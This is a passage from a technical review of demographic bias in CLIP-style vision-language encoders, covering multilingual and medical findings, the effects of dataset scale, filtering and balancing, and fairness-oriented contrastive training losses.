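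Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested three multilingual CLIP models in ten languages. One set of prompts described a person as warm or cold, with words such as "friendly" and "threatening". Each model's score was the relative difference in association between two racial groups, averaged over the pairs of groups. With English prompts and FairFace photographs, three English-only models scored between 0.22 and 0.37, and the multilingual models scored 2.24, 2.74 and 4.49. The contrast was similar with a second set of faces.

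A relative measure can exaggerate small differences. If a model applied a word to 1% of one group and 0.2% of another, the score would be 4, even though the model would rarely apply the word to either group.

Other results in the paper are less reliable. The text gives the multilingual model NLLB-CLIP a score of 2.58 for gender and crime in English, but the detailed results list that number under race and crime and give 0.07 for gender. An English-only CLIP model scored 5.28 for race and crime on FairFace, higher than any of the multilingual models in English, which contradicts the claim that multilingual training strengthens every association with crime.

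Al Sahili and colleagues also conclude that bias grows most in languages with few captions. On the warmth prompts, however, NLLB-CLIP's racial score was 4.49 in English and 0.51 in Xhosa, one of the languages with the least data. An AI model translated the prompts, and the researchers checked only a few translations, so some of the differences between languages may come from translation errors.

### Findings on chest X-rays

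Researchers have also applied CLIP-style training to medical scans, using radiologists' reports as captions. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested CheXzero, a chest X-ray model of this kind that identifies a condition by comparing the X-ray with a text prompt about it. On 666 X-rays, its accuracy was similar to or better than that of three radiologists for the three main conditions compared.

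The researchers measured underdiagnosis, meaning how often the model missed a condition that was present. For all three conditions, CheXzero showed larger gaps between groups than the radiologists did, especially between White men and Black women. The size of these gaps is better evidence than the paper's p-values, which go as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶. Such values are implausible for 666 X-rays and probably come from comparing many resampled versions of the same data.

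A larger test used 39,053 X-rays from Spain and 48 radiographic findings. The underdiagnosis rates of men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and the largest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. The rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by more than 20 points for 45 findings. The age gap for tracheostomy tubes was 100 points, so the model caught every case in one group and none in the other. One of the groups probably had very few cases.

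In a large American dataset, CheXzero wrongly labelled sick patients "no finding" more often if they were young, female or Black. Among women, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher for those aged 18 to 40 than for those over 80. The groups it most often mislabelled as healthy were also the ones it least often mislabelled as ill. This suggests that its scores are biased towards "healthy" for some groups, not just less accurate. The training objective could cause this bias if reports on young patients more often describe normal lungs, because the model could then reduce its loss by scoring "no finding" higher whenever an X-ray looks like a young patient's.

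Yang and colleagues fitted linear probes to CheXzero's embeddings of 480 X-rays, balanced by sex, age and race. They measured the probes' performance by AUC, the probability that a random member of a group scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients. Radiologists attempting the same task did well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race. However, they had no practice at the task, while the probes had been trained on labelled examples.

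These probes show that the attributes are readable, but not that they cause the missed diagnoses. Both readable attributes and missed diagnoses can also occur without contrastive training. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes earlier chest X-ray classifiers that also underdiagnosed women and Black patients, and neural networks that can detect a patient's race in scans, though nobody has explained how.

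### Does the bias carry into applications?

Ghate and colleagues conclude that an encoder's biases propagate to image and text retrieval. Ramos and colleagues found no consistent link between an encoder's bias and that of a larger system built on it. Their designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Ghate and colleagues | Ramos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two CLIP models and BLIP-2 | Ten CLIP encoders of similar accuracy |
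| Further training | None | A small network connects each encoder to the same frozen language model |
| Application | Finding text for images and images for text | Answering questions about images and writing captions |
| Each correlation compares | Images or phrases within one model | The ten models with one another |
| Result | Average correlation of 0.83 over 114 analyses | None of 28 correlations significant; the strongest was 0.61 |

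In one test, Ghate and colleagues measured how much closer each face was to 25 pleasant words than to 25 unpleasant ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 words closest to each face from a list of about 20,000 and averaged how pleasant people had rated those words. Both steps use the same similarities, so a high correlation between their results is almost guaranteed. The correlation is still relevant to image search, because a search engine built directly on CLIP ranks pictures by those similarities, but it doesn't establish what happens after further training.

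Ramos and colleagues tested that case, but with only ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so they could easily have missed moderate transfer. Their design would also miss a bias that all ten encoders share. If every encoder linked women with nursing to about the same degree, and every finished system inherited the link, the correlation across systems could be close to zero because there would be almost no variation between them. Ghate and colleagues' correlation within each encoder could still be high.

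Ramos and colleagues suggest that the connecting networks make the encoders' outputs converge, because each network has to suit the same language model. For each system, they listed the similarities between all pairs of test images, then compared the lists. The average agreement between systems rose from 0.940 before the extra training to 0.994 after. But this measure can be high just because all the images within each system have become similar to one another. Even if the systems did converge, they could converge on the same biased arrangement, so convergence would mean only that the choice of encoder matters less.

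A stronger test would weaken one association in a single encoder, keep everything else the same, and check whether the finished system's answers change. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, altered the internal activity of such systems, but they varied gender in the question, not the picture. For example, they asked whether a photograph contained a female nurse and whether it contained a male nurse, and replaced one layer's activity with a blend of its activity under the two questions. Changing the later language layers generally affected the answer most. In LLaVA, one of the systems tested, the image encoder never receives the question, so this design can't measure how much bias the encoder contributes.

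They also weakened six layers of one LLaVA model directly. A layer's effect on the answers in the first test correlated only weakly (0.33) with its effect on the bias score in the second. Where weakening the image layers changed the score, the model may have become worse at processing images and answered "no" more often.

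## What larger, filtered or balanced datasets change

Engineers who train a CLIP-style encoder can collect more image-caption pairs, filter out poor ones, or adjust how often each group appears with each word. Two large comparisons of existing encoders seem to conflict over filtering, in large part because they measure different things. One links filtered data to higher accuracy for the worst-served group, and the other links it to stronger associations between groups and concepts.

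### More captions from the web

The ideal similarity scores depend on relative co-occurrence, so doubling a dataset without changing its make-up would leave them the same. More data can still help a real encoder pick up rarer and subtler patterns. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* tested 43 CLIP models and found that only those trained on the largest dataset showed human-like impressions of traits that nobody can see in a face, such as trustworthiness.

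A larger web collection may also differ in content. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, a later collection of 2.3 billion English pairs. They ran a hate-speech detector on millions of captions from each. It flagged 0.298% of the captions from LAION-400M and 0.344% of those from LAION-2B-en, a relative increase of about 15%. But LAION's curators had also lowered the minimum CLIP similarity for including a pair from 0.3 to 0.28, so the increase may not be due to size alone.

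Birhane and colleagues tested three large encoders of the same design on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. Each encoder assigned every portrait one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

| Training data | All faces labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|
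| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

The jump to 77.4% is alarming, but it comes from one encoder per dataset. The researchers acknowledge that other labels, prompts or network designs could reverse the results, and that batch size and training length probably mattered too. People also rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", and the other seven labels are all offensive. The test is therefore better evidence of which offensive label an encoder matches to a face than of how often it would choose one in ordinary use.

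The rates are much lower with other labels. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested encoders trained on the same two LAION collections in *Data Matters Most*. On FairFace, the large encoder gave about 3% of faces a crime-related label whichever collection it was trained on. But the relative gap between racial groups widened from 2.76 to 4.02, the same direction of change that Birhane and colleagues found. Relative gaps can look large when the labels are rare.

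When LAION was enlarged, 14 bias scores rose and ten fell across two encoder sizes, two sets of photographs and six measures of bias. The paper nonetheless concludes that enlarging the dataset made bias worse throughout.

Al Sahili and colleagues also compared LAION-400M with OpenAI's dataset of the same size. For crime labels on FairFace, the large encoder trained on LAION had a wider gap between men and women (2.18 against 0.23) and a narrower gap between racial groups (2.76 against 5.28). With the small encoder, LAION gave the narrower gender gap (0.45 against 1.19). The source of the data seems to matter, but comparing so few encoders isn't enough to establish which source is fairer.

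### Filtering and the worst-served group

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public encoders on three zero-shot tasks. ImageNet measures general accuracy. The CelebA task is again to identify blond hair, with gender as the misleading cue. In UrbanCars, the encoder has to tell city cars from country cars in composite images with two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow.

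The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if a larger model or dataset always goes with a better score and 0 if there is no such trend.

| Score | Correlation with model size | Correlation with dataset size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Worst-group accuracy, UrbanCars | 0.05 | 0.41 |

Only CelebA involves a demographic attribute. Model size hardly matters when two cues mislead the encoder, but that result concerns scenery and objects and may not carry over to a combination such as gender and age.

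Larger encoders are often trained on better data too, so the researchers also compared encoders that differed only in size. Across 26 such comparisons, the larger encoder averaged 2.6 points higher accuracy on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results vary a lot. Four encoders trained on LAION-2B, from smallest to largest, scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%.

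Larger encoders may make more use of context. On UrbanCars pictures, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both contextual cues agreed with the type of car and 0.16 when both were misleading. For dataset size, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.54.

Sarridis and colleagues found a larger difference between two datasets of similar size. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars averaged 78.7% for encoders trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, and 54.1% for those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered. They attribute the gap of about 25 points to curation alone.

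That claim is probably too strong. DFNDR-2B was released with MobileCLIP2, a family of encoders that has its own design and training method and averaged 80.1%. The other dataset was probably filtered. The MetaCLIP project released encoders trained on 2.5 billion curated pairs from Common Crawl, and the comparison may have used these.

Encoders trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered dataset, and those trained on CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered one of about the same size, both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, the encoders trained on filtered data did much better, averaging 81.1% against 52.7%. However, the two groups of encoders weren't matched in other respects, and those trained on filtered data were also far more accurate on ImageNet. Filtering may have helped them recognise hair colour in everyone, rather than only making them rely less on gender.

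### How the same filter can look good and bad

Encoders trained on DFN-5B averaged 86.2% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, the highest of any dataset. DFN stands for data filtering network, a neural network that scores image-caption pairs so that engineers can keep the best ones. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) note in *SigLIP 2* that this network was fine-tuned on ImageNet and two collections of captioned photographs, so it favours data that resembles common benchmarks.

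DFN data also produced the strongest associations in a study of 131 CLIP models. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on each model and used a regression to separate the effects of data, design and size. Their reference dataset was CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names with a "person" token. Effect sizes were higher than with CC12M by 0.61 for DFN, 0.40 for CommonPool, 0.36 for DataComp, 0.33 for LAION and 0.31 for MetaCLIP. The effects of network design, model size and dataset size were not statistically significant.

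An encoder can have both high worst-group accuracy and a strong association. In an invented example, each photograph's score is its similarity to "blond hair" minus its similarity to "dark hair", and the encoder answers "blond" when the score is positive. The score depends on both actual hair colour and gender, because the encoder associates blond hair with women. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01.

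| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of hair colour | ±0.02 | ±0.04 |
| Effect of gender | ±0.01 | ±0.015 |
| Average result for blond men | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 84% | 99% |
| Effect size between women and men with the same hair colour | 1.41 | 1.66 |

Encoder B has a stronger gender association, but it makes fewer mistakes about blond men because it recognises hair colour much better. Worst-group accuracy depends on whether the right cue (hair colour) outweighs the wrong one (gender), while an association test measures only the wrong cue, relative to how much the photographs vary. Ghate and colleagues tested how strongly the encoder associated each group with pleasantness or unpleasantness. That test has no right answer, so better recognition can't compensate for the association.

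However, the regression doesn't isolate social bias, because eight of the 26 tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. In those tests, stronger associations correlated with better performance on 35 other tasks, at 0.44 to 0.82. An encoder that reliably recognises wasps and rifles should associate them less strongly with pleasantness than it does roses and violins, and this could account for part of DFN's high figure.

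Results for people were less consistent. In tests that used only images, a stronger association between White people and pleasantness correlated with better performance (0.35), but most other correlations for race and age weren't significant. The researchers expected women to be closer to pleasant concepts, as earlier studies had found. In two of the four kinds of test, better encoders associated pleasantness less with women and more with men (−0.51 and −0.27). Filtering for performance clearly doesn't remove social associations, but there is weaker evidence that it generally strengthens them.

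CommonPool's figure also complicates the conclusion about filtering, because it was higher than the figure for DataComp, which consists of pairs filtered from the same pool. Ghate and colleagues count versions of CommonPool as filtered data, but Sarridis and colleagues describe it as unfiltered.

A filter could still plausibly strengthen an association. Suppose women appear in 80% of the pictures captioned "nurse", and the filter's similarity scores average 0.30 for women and 0.28 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A cut-off of 0.30 keeps half of the women's pictures but only 31% of the men's, which raises the women's share to 87%. An encoder trained on the filtered data would then learn a stronger association, and engineers could use that encoder to build another filter.

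Birhane and colleagues give examples of how this could affect Black people. When they switched from the encoder trained on LAION-400M to the one trained on LAION-2B-en, the similarity between four photographs of Black people and the caption "A photo of a criminal" rose above LAION's cut-off of 0.28. A filter built on the newer encoder would have accepted that caption for those photographs.

### Balancing groups and words

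Unlike quality filtering, balancing is designed to change who appears with which words. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested it by training more than 150 CLIP models on a billion image-caption pairs each. Resampling groups had mixed results in image-only training, but captions also let engineers balance how often each group appears with a concept.

They distinguish two kinds of bias in a dataset. Let $s_k$ be 1 if an example belongs to group k and 0 otherwise, let $\pi_k$ be the share that engineers want the group to have, and let $y_r$ be 1 if the example involves concept r, such as an occupation. Then

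$$
\text{representation bias} = \max_k \left|\pi_k - \mathbb{E}[s_k]\right|
$$

$$
\text{association bias} = \max_{k,r} \left|\mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 0]\right|
$$

Representation bias is the largest gap between a group's actual share and its target. If 80% of the pictures show men and the target is 50%, the bias is 0.3. Association bias is the largest difference in how often a concept appears with a group and without it. The same definitions apply to a model, using its predicted probabilities instead of the labels.

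A dataset can have association bias without representation bias. Suppose it has 100 pictures of one person each, 50 of women and 50 of men, and 17 of the women and 3 of the men are nurses. Representation bias is zero, but 34% of the women and 6% of the men are nurses, so association bias is 0.28.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reduce both biases with an algorithm called Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4). It gives each example a weight q between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of keeping it. The weights should satisfy

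$$
\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)]\right| \le \epsilon_R, \qquad \left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)\,y_r]\right| \le \epsilon_D
$$

for every group and concept, where the two ε are small tolerances. The first condition brings each group to its target share, and the second makes group and concept uncorrelated. Both labels are either 0 or 1, so zero correlation means that knowing one gives no information about the other.

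In the set of 100 pictures, this means keeping as many female nurses as male ones, and as many women as men among everyone else:

| | Women before → after | Men before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 17 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Others | 33 → 33 | 47 → 33 |

Only 72 pictures remain, and one person in 12 in each group is now a nurse. On real web data, M4 discarded only about 10% of examples, presumably because many pairs involve no people or occupations. If M4 can't meet all the conditions at once, it allows some violations but keeps them as small as possible.

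A classifier labels gender and occupation in each image, and a text search labels them in the caption. The researchers keep the two sets of labels separate because merging them can hide a correlation. In their example with eight pairs, gender and occupation are uncorrelated if a label counts when it appears in either the image or the caption, but the correlation within the images alone is above 0.5. M4 therefore balances every combination, including gender in the image with occupation in the caption. This covers a photograph of a woman captioned "nurse" even if the caption doesn't mention her gender.

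### Why late balancing works for one bias

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched some models between original and balanced data partway through training to see how quickly CLIP learns and unlearns each bias. They measured representation bias by having each model match 8,000 ImageNet pictures to either "man" or "woman". Most ImageNet pictures aren't labelled as showing people, so the model should favour neither word on average. For association bias, they compared the probabilities the model gave to occupations for men and for women.

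Representation bias depended mostly on the data used at the end of training. Using balanced data for only the final 10% of training greatly reduced it. A model trained on balanced data and then briefly on the original data lost much of the benefit.

Association bias instead changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. It also grew as training on the original data continued. The researchers therefore recommend using balanced data from the start.

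A likely reason for the difference is how often each bias comes up in training. A general preference for "man" over "woman" involves two very common concepts, and shifting their text embeddings could change the preference for all pictures at once. In one of the paper's test runs, M4's target was 12% of examples for each gender. At that rate, a batch of 16,384 pairs has nearly 2,000 examples of each, and the last 10% of training has about 6,100 batches.

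Each occupation, by contrast, has its own association with gender. A job named in one caption out of 100,000 would come up only about 1,000 times in those 6,100 batches. Training therefore provides far fewer examples that could correct that association, and correcting it for one job may have little effect on the others.

Balancing the data weakened the association between gender and occupations, but the models still encoded gender. They could distinguish men from women in photographs about as well as the original models, with no statistically significant difference.

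### Why more balancing can backfire

Balancing gender and occupation directly may leave indirect links between them. For example, CLIP might associate pilots with men because cockpits resemble machines, which appear with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers therefore made another version of the dataset in which they also removed correlations between gender and 42 proxies from a list generated by a language model, including "briefcase", "scrubs", "car" and "phone".

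The proxies further reduced representation bias, especially in models with large embeddings trained on a lot of data. This makes sense if the model prefers "man" for a picture of an empty car because captions mention men alongside cars. Removing that correlation leaves nothing linking the car to either gender. Many ImageNet pictures show everyday objects, so balancing the data for such objects should help on this test.

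For association bias, however, adding proxies gave worse results than balancing occupations alone. Each proxy adds conditions for M4 to meet, so reducing a correlation between gender and "toothbrush" may leave a larger one between gender and "nurse". If the list of proxies is incomplete, balancing can also strengthen the overall dependence on gender, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out, because the indirect links it removes may have been offsetting those that remain.

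### The cost in accuracy

Balancing improved image classification on average but made the models worse at retrieval, or matching photographs with their captions. This was mainly because M4 had removed many examples with people in them, rather than because of gender. An object detector found about 25% fewer adults in the balanced data. The loss mattered more for retrieval because roughly 40% of the captions in COCO, a standard retrieval test, mention people, while few ImageNet pictures have labels about them.

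The researchers checked this by randomly dropping examples with people, without balancing the data. Classification improved and retrieval got worse, as with M4. They also tried keeping the examples and replacing words such as "female" and "gentlemen" with neutral ones, which had little effect on either task. But an encoder trained on neutral captions would learn less about gender, which it needs to know about for image search.

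The drawback disappeared in a later test with SigLIP and better data. The researchers first removed pairs whose image and caption matched poorly. They then trained two encoders on 10 billion examples each, one with balancing that included the proxies and one without balancing. To measure association bias, they had each encoder choose which of two people, one man and one woman, had a given job. The gap below is the difference between how often the encoder chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the job where that difference was largest.

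| Measure | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap for any job, FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Largest gap for any job, UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| Largest gap for any job, MIAP (everyday photographs) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| Zero-shot accuracy, ImageNet | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Correct caption among the top five, COCO | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| Correct image among the top five, COCO | 73.4% | 73.7% |

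Balancing no longer reduced accuracy, although the test can't separate the effect of better data from the effects of a different loss and longer training. Much of the bias remained. With a gap of 29.9 points, the encoder still chose one gender about 65% of the time for the most affected job. Labelling errors, proxies missing from the list and indirect links between words could all contribute. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but isn't enough on its own.

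### What developers of recent encoders do

SigLIP 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, uses this kind of balancing in a full-scale encoder. Its training data comes from a collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion captions in 109 languages, and 90% of the pairs are from English web pages. Tschannen and colleagues filter the data to reduce bias in "representation and association" with respect to sensitive attributes, and they report that the new data mixture improved fairness. The filtering method is almost certainly M4, since it targets the same two biases and four of the researchers worked on both papers. The original M4 experiments used only English captions, so they don't show how well the filter works on the 10% of pairs from non-English pages.

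The two smallest kinds of SigLIP 2 encoder have an extra training stage of four billion examples, in which a larger model helps choose the image-text pairs that the small one can learn most from. If this selection changes how often men and women appear, it could undo some of the balancing, because representation bias depends heavily on the last data an encoder sees.

Sarridis and colleagues' results allow a limited outside comparison of SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Across four combinations of encoder size and image resolution, the models' worst-group accuracy on CelebA differed by at most 1.2 points, and each model was ahead in two. These results don't contradict the claim of improved fairness, because the published version of M4 balances gender against occupations and everyday objects, not hair colour.

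Meta CLIP 2 uses a different kind of balancing, which evens out topics but not the people who appear with them. According to Sarridis and colleagues, the original MetaCLIP selected image-text pairs from the web by balancing them across a list of concepts, to reproduce the make-up of OpenAI's private dataset, and Meta CLIP 2 extends the method to a broader range of data. If women make up 85% of the pictures captioned "nurse", keeping a random tenth of those pictures leaves their share at about 85%.

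Encoders trained on Meta CLIP 2's data averaged 84.2% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, among the best results for any dataset, but only 49.7% on UrbanCars. On UrbanCars, the smaller of two encoders trained on the same data at the same image resolution scored 76.8% and the larger scored 31.2%.

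## Choosing pairs so that a sensitive attribute no longer helps

A perfect marker for a group lowers the InfoNCE loss by ln((1 + R)/(1 + pR)), where p is the share of negatives that come from the anchor's own group. If all the negatives come from that group, p is 1 and the reduction is zero. Engineers can therefore remove the reward for encoding gender by comparing women only with women and men only with men. This approach changes only which photographs the loss compares, whereas data balancing discards photographs and LateTVG prunes part of the encoder.

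Encoding gender then even makes the task slightly harder. Suppose again that a group marker takes up a tenth of each embedding's squared length. In a batch of women, the marker adds 0.1 to every similarity, which doesn't affect the softmax. It also shrinks the differences between similarities by a tenth, which makes the positive harder to pick out.

### What the restriction guarantees

Robinson and colleagues prove a version of this principle. Their Proposition 2 covers the case where the anchor, the positive and all the negatives have the same values for a set of features S. Every encoder that reaches the lowest possible loss then suppresses S, leaving no trace of it in the embeddings. Under their Proposition 1, only some of the encoders that reach the lowest possible loss suppress S.

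The contrastive loss is lowest when the embeddings being compared are spread evenly over the sphere. If training compares women only with women and men only with men, reaching that minimum requires each group's embeddings to cover the whole sphere evenly, so an embedding's position gives no clue to gender.

Robinson and colleagues used the proposition to explain why hard negatives improve some features at the expense of others, not to make encoders fairer. Like Proposition 1, it assumes that features are independent, which gender and clothing are not.

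Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset wear scrubs and the rest wear suits, while 80% of the men wear suits and the rest wear scrubs. Each batch contains only one gender. A batch of five women might include four in scrubs and one in a suit. For the woman in the suit, clothing rules out all eight negatives, which are two views of each of the other four women. For each of the others, it rules out two of the eight. Clothing helps in the same way in batches of men. The encoder therefore learns to tell scrubs from suits without ever comparing a man with a woman, and guessing gender from clothing will be right 80% of the time.

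In large batches restricted to one gender, a perfect clothing feature would lower the loss by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.69 in batches with equal numbers of men and women. The restriction removes all of the incentive to encode gender but only 28% of the incentive to encode clothing.

In theory, an encoder could still hide gender by giving scrubs 80% of the sphere for women and 20% for men. But it would have to detect gender to do this, and an encoder with limited capacity will probably represent clothing the same way for everyone.

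### Conditional contrastive learning

Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, turned the principle into a training method. At each step, they choose one value z of the sensitive attribute, fill the batch with examples that have it, and apply the contrastive loss as usual. Ma, Tsai and colleagues, in *Conditional Contrastive Learning for Improving Fairness in Self-Supervised Learning*, applied the method to faces. Training maximises

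$$
\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\operatorname{mean}_{i}\left(s_{ii} - \log \operatorname{mean}_{j}\, e^{s_{ij}}\right)\right]
$$

where i and j run over the images in a batch from group z, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the first view of image i and the second view of image j, divided by the temperature. They prove that this quantity is a lower bound on conditional mutual information, which here means how much two views reveal about each other once the group is known.

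The bound doesn't guarantee that the embeddings contain no information about gender. If an encoder added gender to every embedding, the mutual information between the two views' embeddings, conditional on gender, would stay the same. The objective gives no reward for encoding gender, but the only penalty is the space it takes up in the embedding.

Tsai and colleagues measured how much speaker information remains in speech encoders trained on 100 hours of English from 251 speakers. When each comparison used recordings from only one speaker, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the speaker fell from 93.4% to 72.0%. Accuracy at recognising speech sounds barely changed, from 63.6% to 63.8%. With so many speakers, 72% is still far above guessing, so the embeddings kept a lot of information about who was speaking. One reason could be background noise, which varies between a speaker's recordings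 and may still help to match them.

For faces, Ma and colleagues measured the decisions of a classifier trained on the embeddings. The gap below is the difference between two groups in correct "yes" answers plus the difference in wrong "yes" answers.

| Task and sensitive attribute | Accuracy, SimCLR → conditional | Gap, SimCLR → conditional |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, attractive, by gender | 81.7% → 82.1% | 21.2 → 10.1 points |
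| CelebA, wavy hair, by gender | 67.7% → 67.7% | 35.5 → 18.9 points |
| CelebA, smiling, by gender | 89.3% → 89.7% | 14.2 → 6.0 points |
| UTKFace, by race | 78.0% → 78.5% | 42.1 → 15.6 points |

The method cut every gap by nearly half or more without lowering accuracy. The UTKFace result is harder to interpret because the predicted label is gender in the paper's results but age in its experimental details.

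### Why class labels can make the problem worse

Supervised contrastive learning has an additional problem because it treats everyone with the same class label as a positive. Park and colleagues show that if the label correlates with gender, learning gender brings positives closer together. In CelebA's training set, women make up 77% of people labeled "attractive" and 38% of the others. Moving a woman with this label closer to all women therefore makes her more similar to most of her positives but only a minority of her negatives. Moving a man with this label closer to all men has the opposite effect, but women with the label outnumber men with it by 3.4 to 1.

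The proof uses an idealised dataset with two labels, one with r women for every man and the other with r men for every woman. Among positive pairs, which share a label, there are r² + 1 same-gender pairs for every 2r mixed ones, or ten for every six if r is 3. In the whole batch, half of the people share the anchor's gender. Learning gender therefore raises the average similarity of positive pairs without raising that of the whole batch, which lowers the loss.

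The theorem requires r to exceed the square of the number of labels, or 4 in this case, and CelebA's ratios for attractiveness fall short at 3.4 and 1.6. With two labels, however, same-gender pairs still outnumber mixed ones at any imbalance, because r² + 1 − 2r = (r − 1)². The proof also assumes that similarities within a gender rise about as fast as those between genders fall. The theorem is better at explaining why the loss rewards encoding gender than at predicting how much an encoder will learn about it.

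### A loss that penalises gender

Park and colleagues' fair loss keeps all the positives but restricts the negatives to people who have a different label and the same sensitive attribute as the anchor:

$$
\ell_{ip} = \log\sum_{n\in N(i)} e^{s_{in}} - s_{ip}, \qquad L_{\text{fair}} = \sum_i \operatorname{mean}_{p\in P(i)}\, \ell_{ip}
$$

P(i) contains the positives of anchor i, N(i) contains the restricted negatives, and $s_{ij}$ is now the similarity between any two views i and j, divided by the temperature. If the anchor is a woman labeled "attractive" and the positive is another woman, encoding gender doesn't help, because the negatives are women too. If the positive is a man, encoding gender makes him less similar to the anchor and the negatives more similar to it. At a temperature of 0.1, a gender marker that makes up a tenth of the embedding's squared length lowers $s_{ip}$ by 1 and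 raises each $s_{in}$ by 1, which adds 2 to $\ell_{ip}$. Conditional contrastive learning can't impose this penalty because it has no positives from the other group.

The fair loss still gives more weight to larger groups, because they supply more anchors and more positives. Park and colleagues correct this with group-wise normalisation:

$$
L_{\text{fair+}} = \sum_{g}\operatorname{mean}_{i\in g}\,\sum_{k}\operatorname{mean}_{p\in P_k(i)}\, \ell_{ip}
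$$

Here g runs over groups with the same label and attribute, such as men with the label "attractive", and $P_k(i)$ contains the positives whose attribute has value k. CelebA's training set has 64,589 women and 19,014 men with this label. After normalisation, the two groups have equal total weight, both as anchors and as positives. The share of the weight on mixed-gender pairs for this label rises from 35% to 50%, which strengthens the penalty on gender.

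The table gives the gap in percentage points, followed by accuracy. This gap is an average over the labels and answers, whereas Ma and colleagues use a sum.

| Label, by attribute | Supervised contrastive | Fair loss | Fair loss, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, by gender | 30.5 / 80.5% | 11.5 / 79.1% | 6.5 / 79.1% |
| Attractive, by age | 21.7 / 80.1% | 13.0 / 79.1% | 12.4 / 79.1% |
| Big nose, by gender | 20.7 / 84.6% | 7.0 / 82.1% | 4.7 / 82.9% |
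| Bags under eyes, by gender | 20.8 / 84.3% | 3.8 / 82.7% | 3.0 / 83.4% |
| Attractive, by gender and age | 24.4 / 81.7% | 19.9 / 79.4% | 17.0 / 77.2% |

Restricting the negatives accounts for most of the improvement. The loss works much less well when applied to gender and age together: accuracy falls by 4.5 points, and a gap of 17 points remains. A small gap is also possible without contrastive training. A method in which one network learns from another's features, averaged over the groups, had a gap of 7.4 points between genders when predicting attractiveness, with 78.0% accuracy.

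Park and colleagues trained on increasingly unbalanced versions of UTKFace and tested on balanced data. In the training data, one ethnic group had two, three or four times as many men as women, and the other had the reverse. Their method had the smallest gap at every level of imbalance, and its advantage over the other methods grew with the imbalance.

They also tested a version without class labels, which is essentially conditional contrastive learning: the only positive is the other view of the same photograph, and all the negatives share its gender. This reduced the gap on attractiveness from 29.4 to 14.8 points and lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 74.6%. Ma and colleagues found a much smaller gap with SimCLR on the same task, even after allowing for the different measures, but in both studies restricting the negatives to the same gender roughly halved the gap.

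Later training may undo the improvement. When Park and colleagues retrained the encoder together with the final classifier, using a technique meant to remove gender, the gap rose from 6.5 to 20.5 points. They suspect the retraining almost completely replaced what the encoder had learned.

### Positives from the other group

Without class labels, engineers need another way to get positives from the other group. *DualFair* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a generator that takes a person's record, such as a row of census data, and produces a version with the sensitive attribute switched. This counterfactual record becomes the positive, and the negatives come from the person's own group.

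The generator can also change features that depend on the attribute. In one example, switching gender also changed the person's age and relationship status. This could reduce how much of the attribute leaks through correlated features, but only if the generator has learned the right dependencies. An equivalent for photographs would need software that changes a person's apparent gender without changing anything else. That software could introduce biases too.

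On a dataset for predicting income, an ordinary contrastive method had an AUC of 0.90 and predicted high incomes for men and women at rates 19 points apart. Han and colleagues' method cut the difference to 3 points, but its AUC was only 0.80.

*FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) uses real people as positives. It pairs each member of the privileged group who has the favourable outcome with someone from the other group who also has it. For example, a high-income man gets a high-income woman as his positive. Everyone else gets a positive with the same outcome from their own group. On the same income data, the difference in favourable predictions between the groups fell from 18.6 points with an ordinary network to 2.6, while accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 84.4%.

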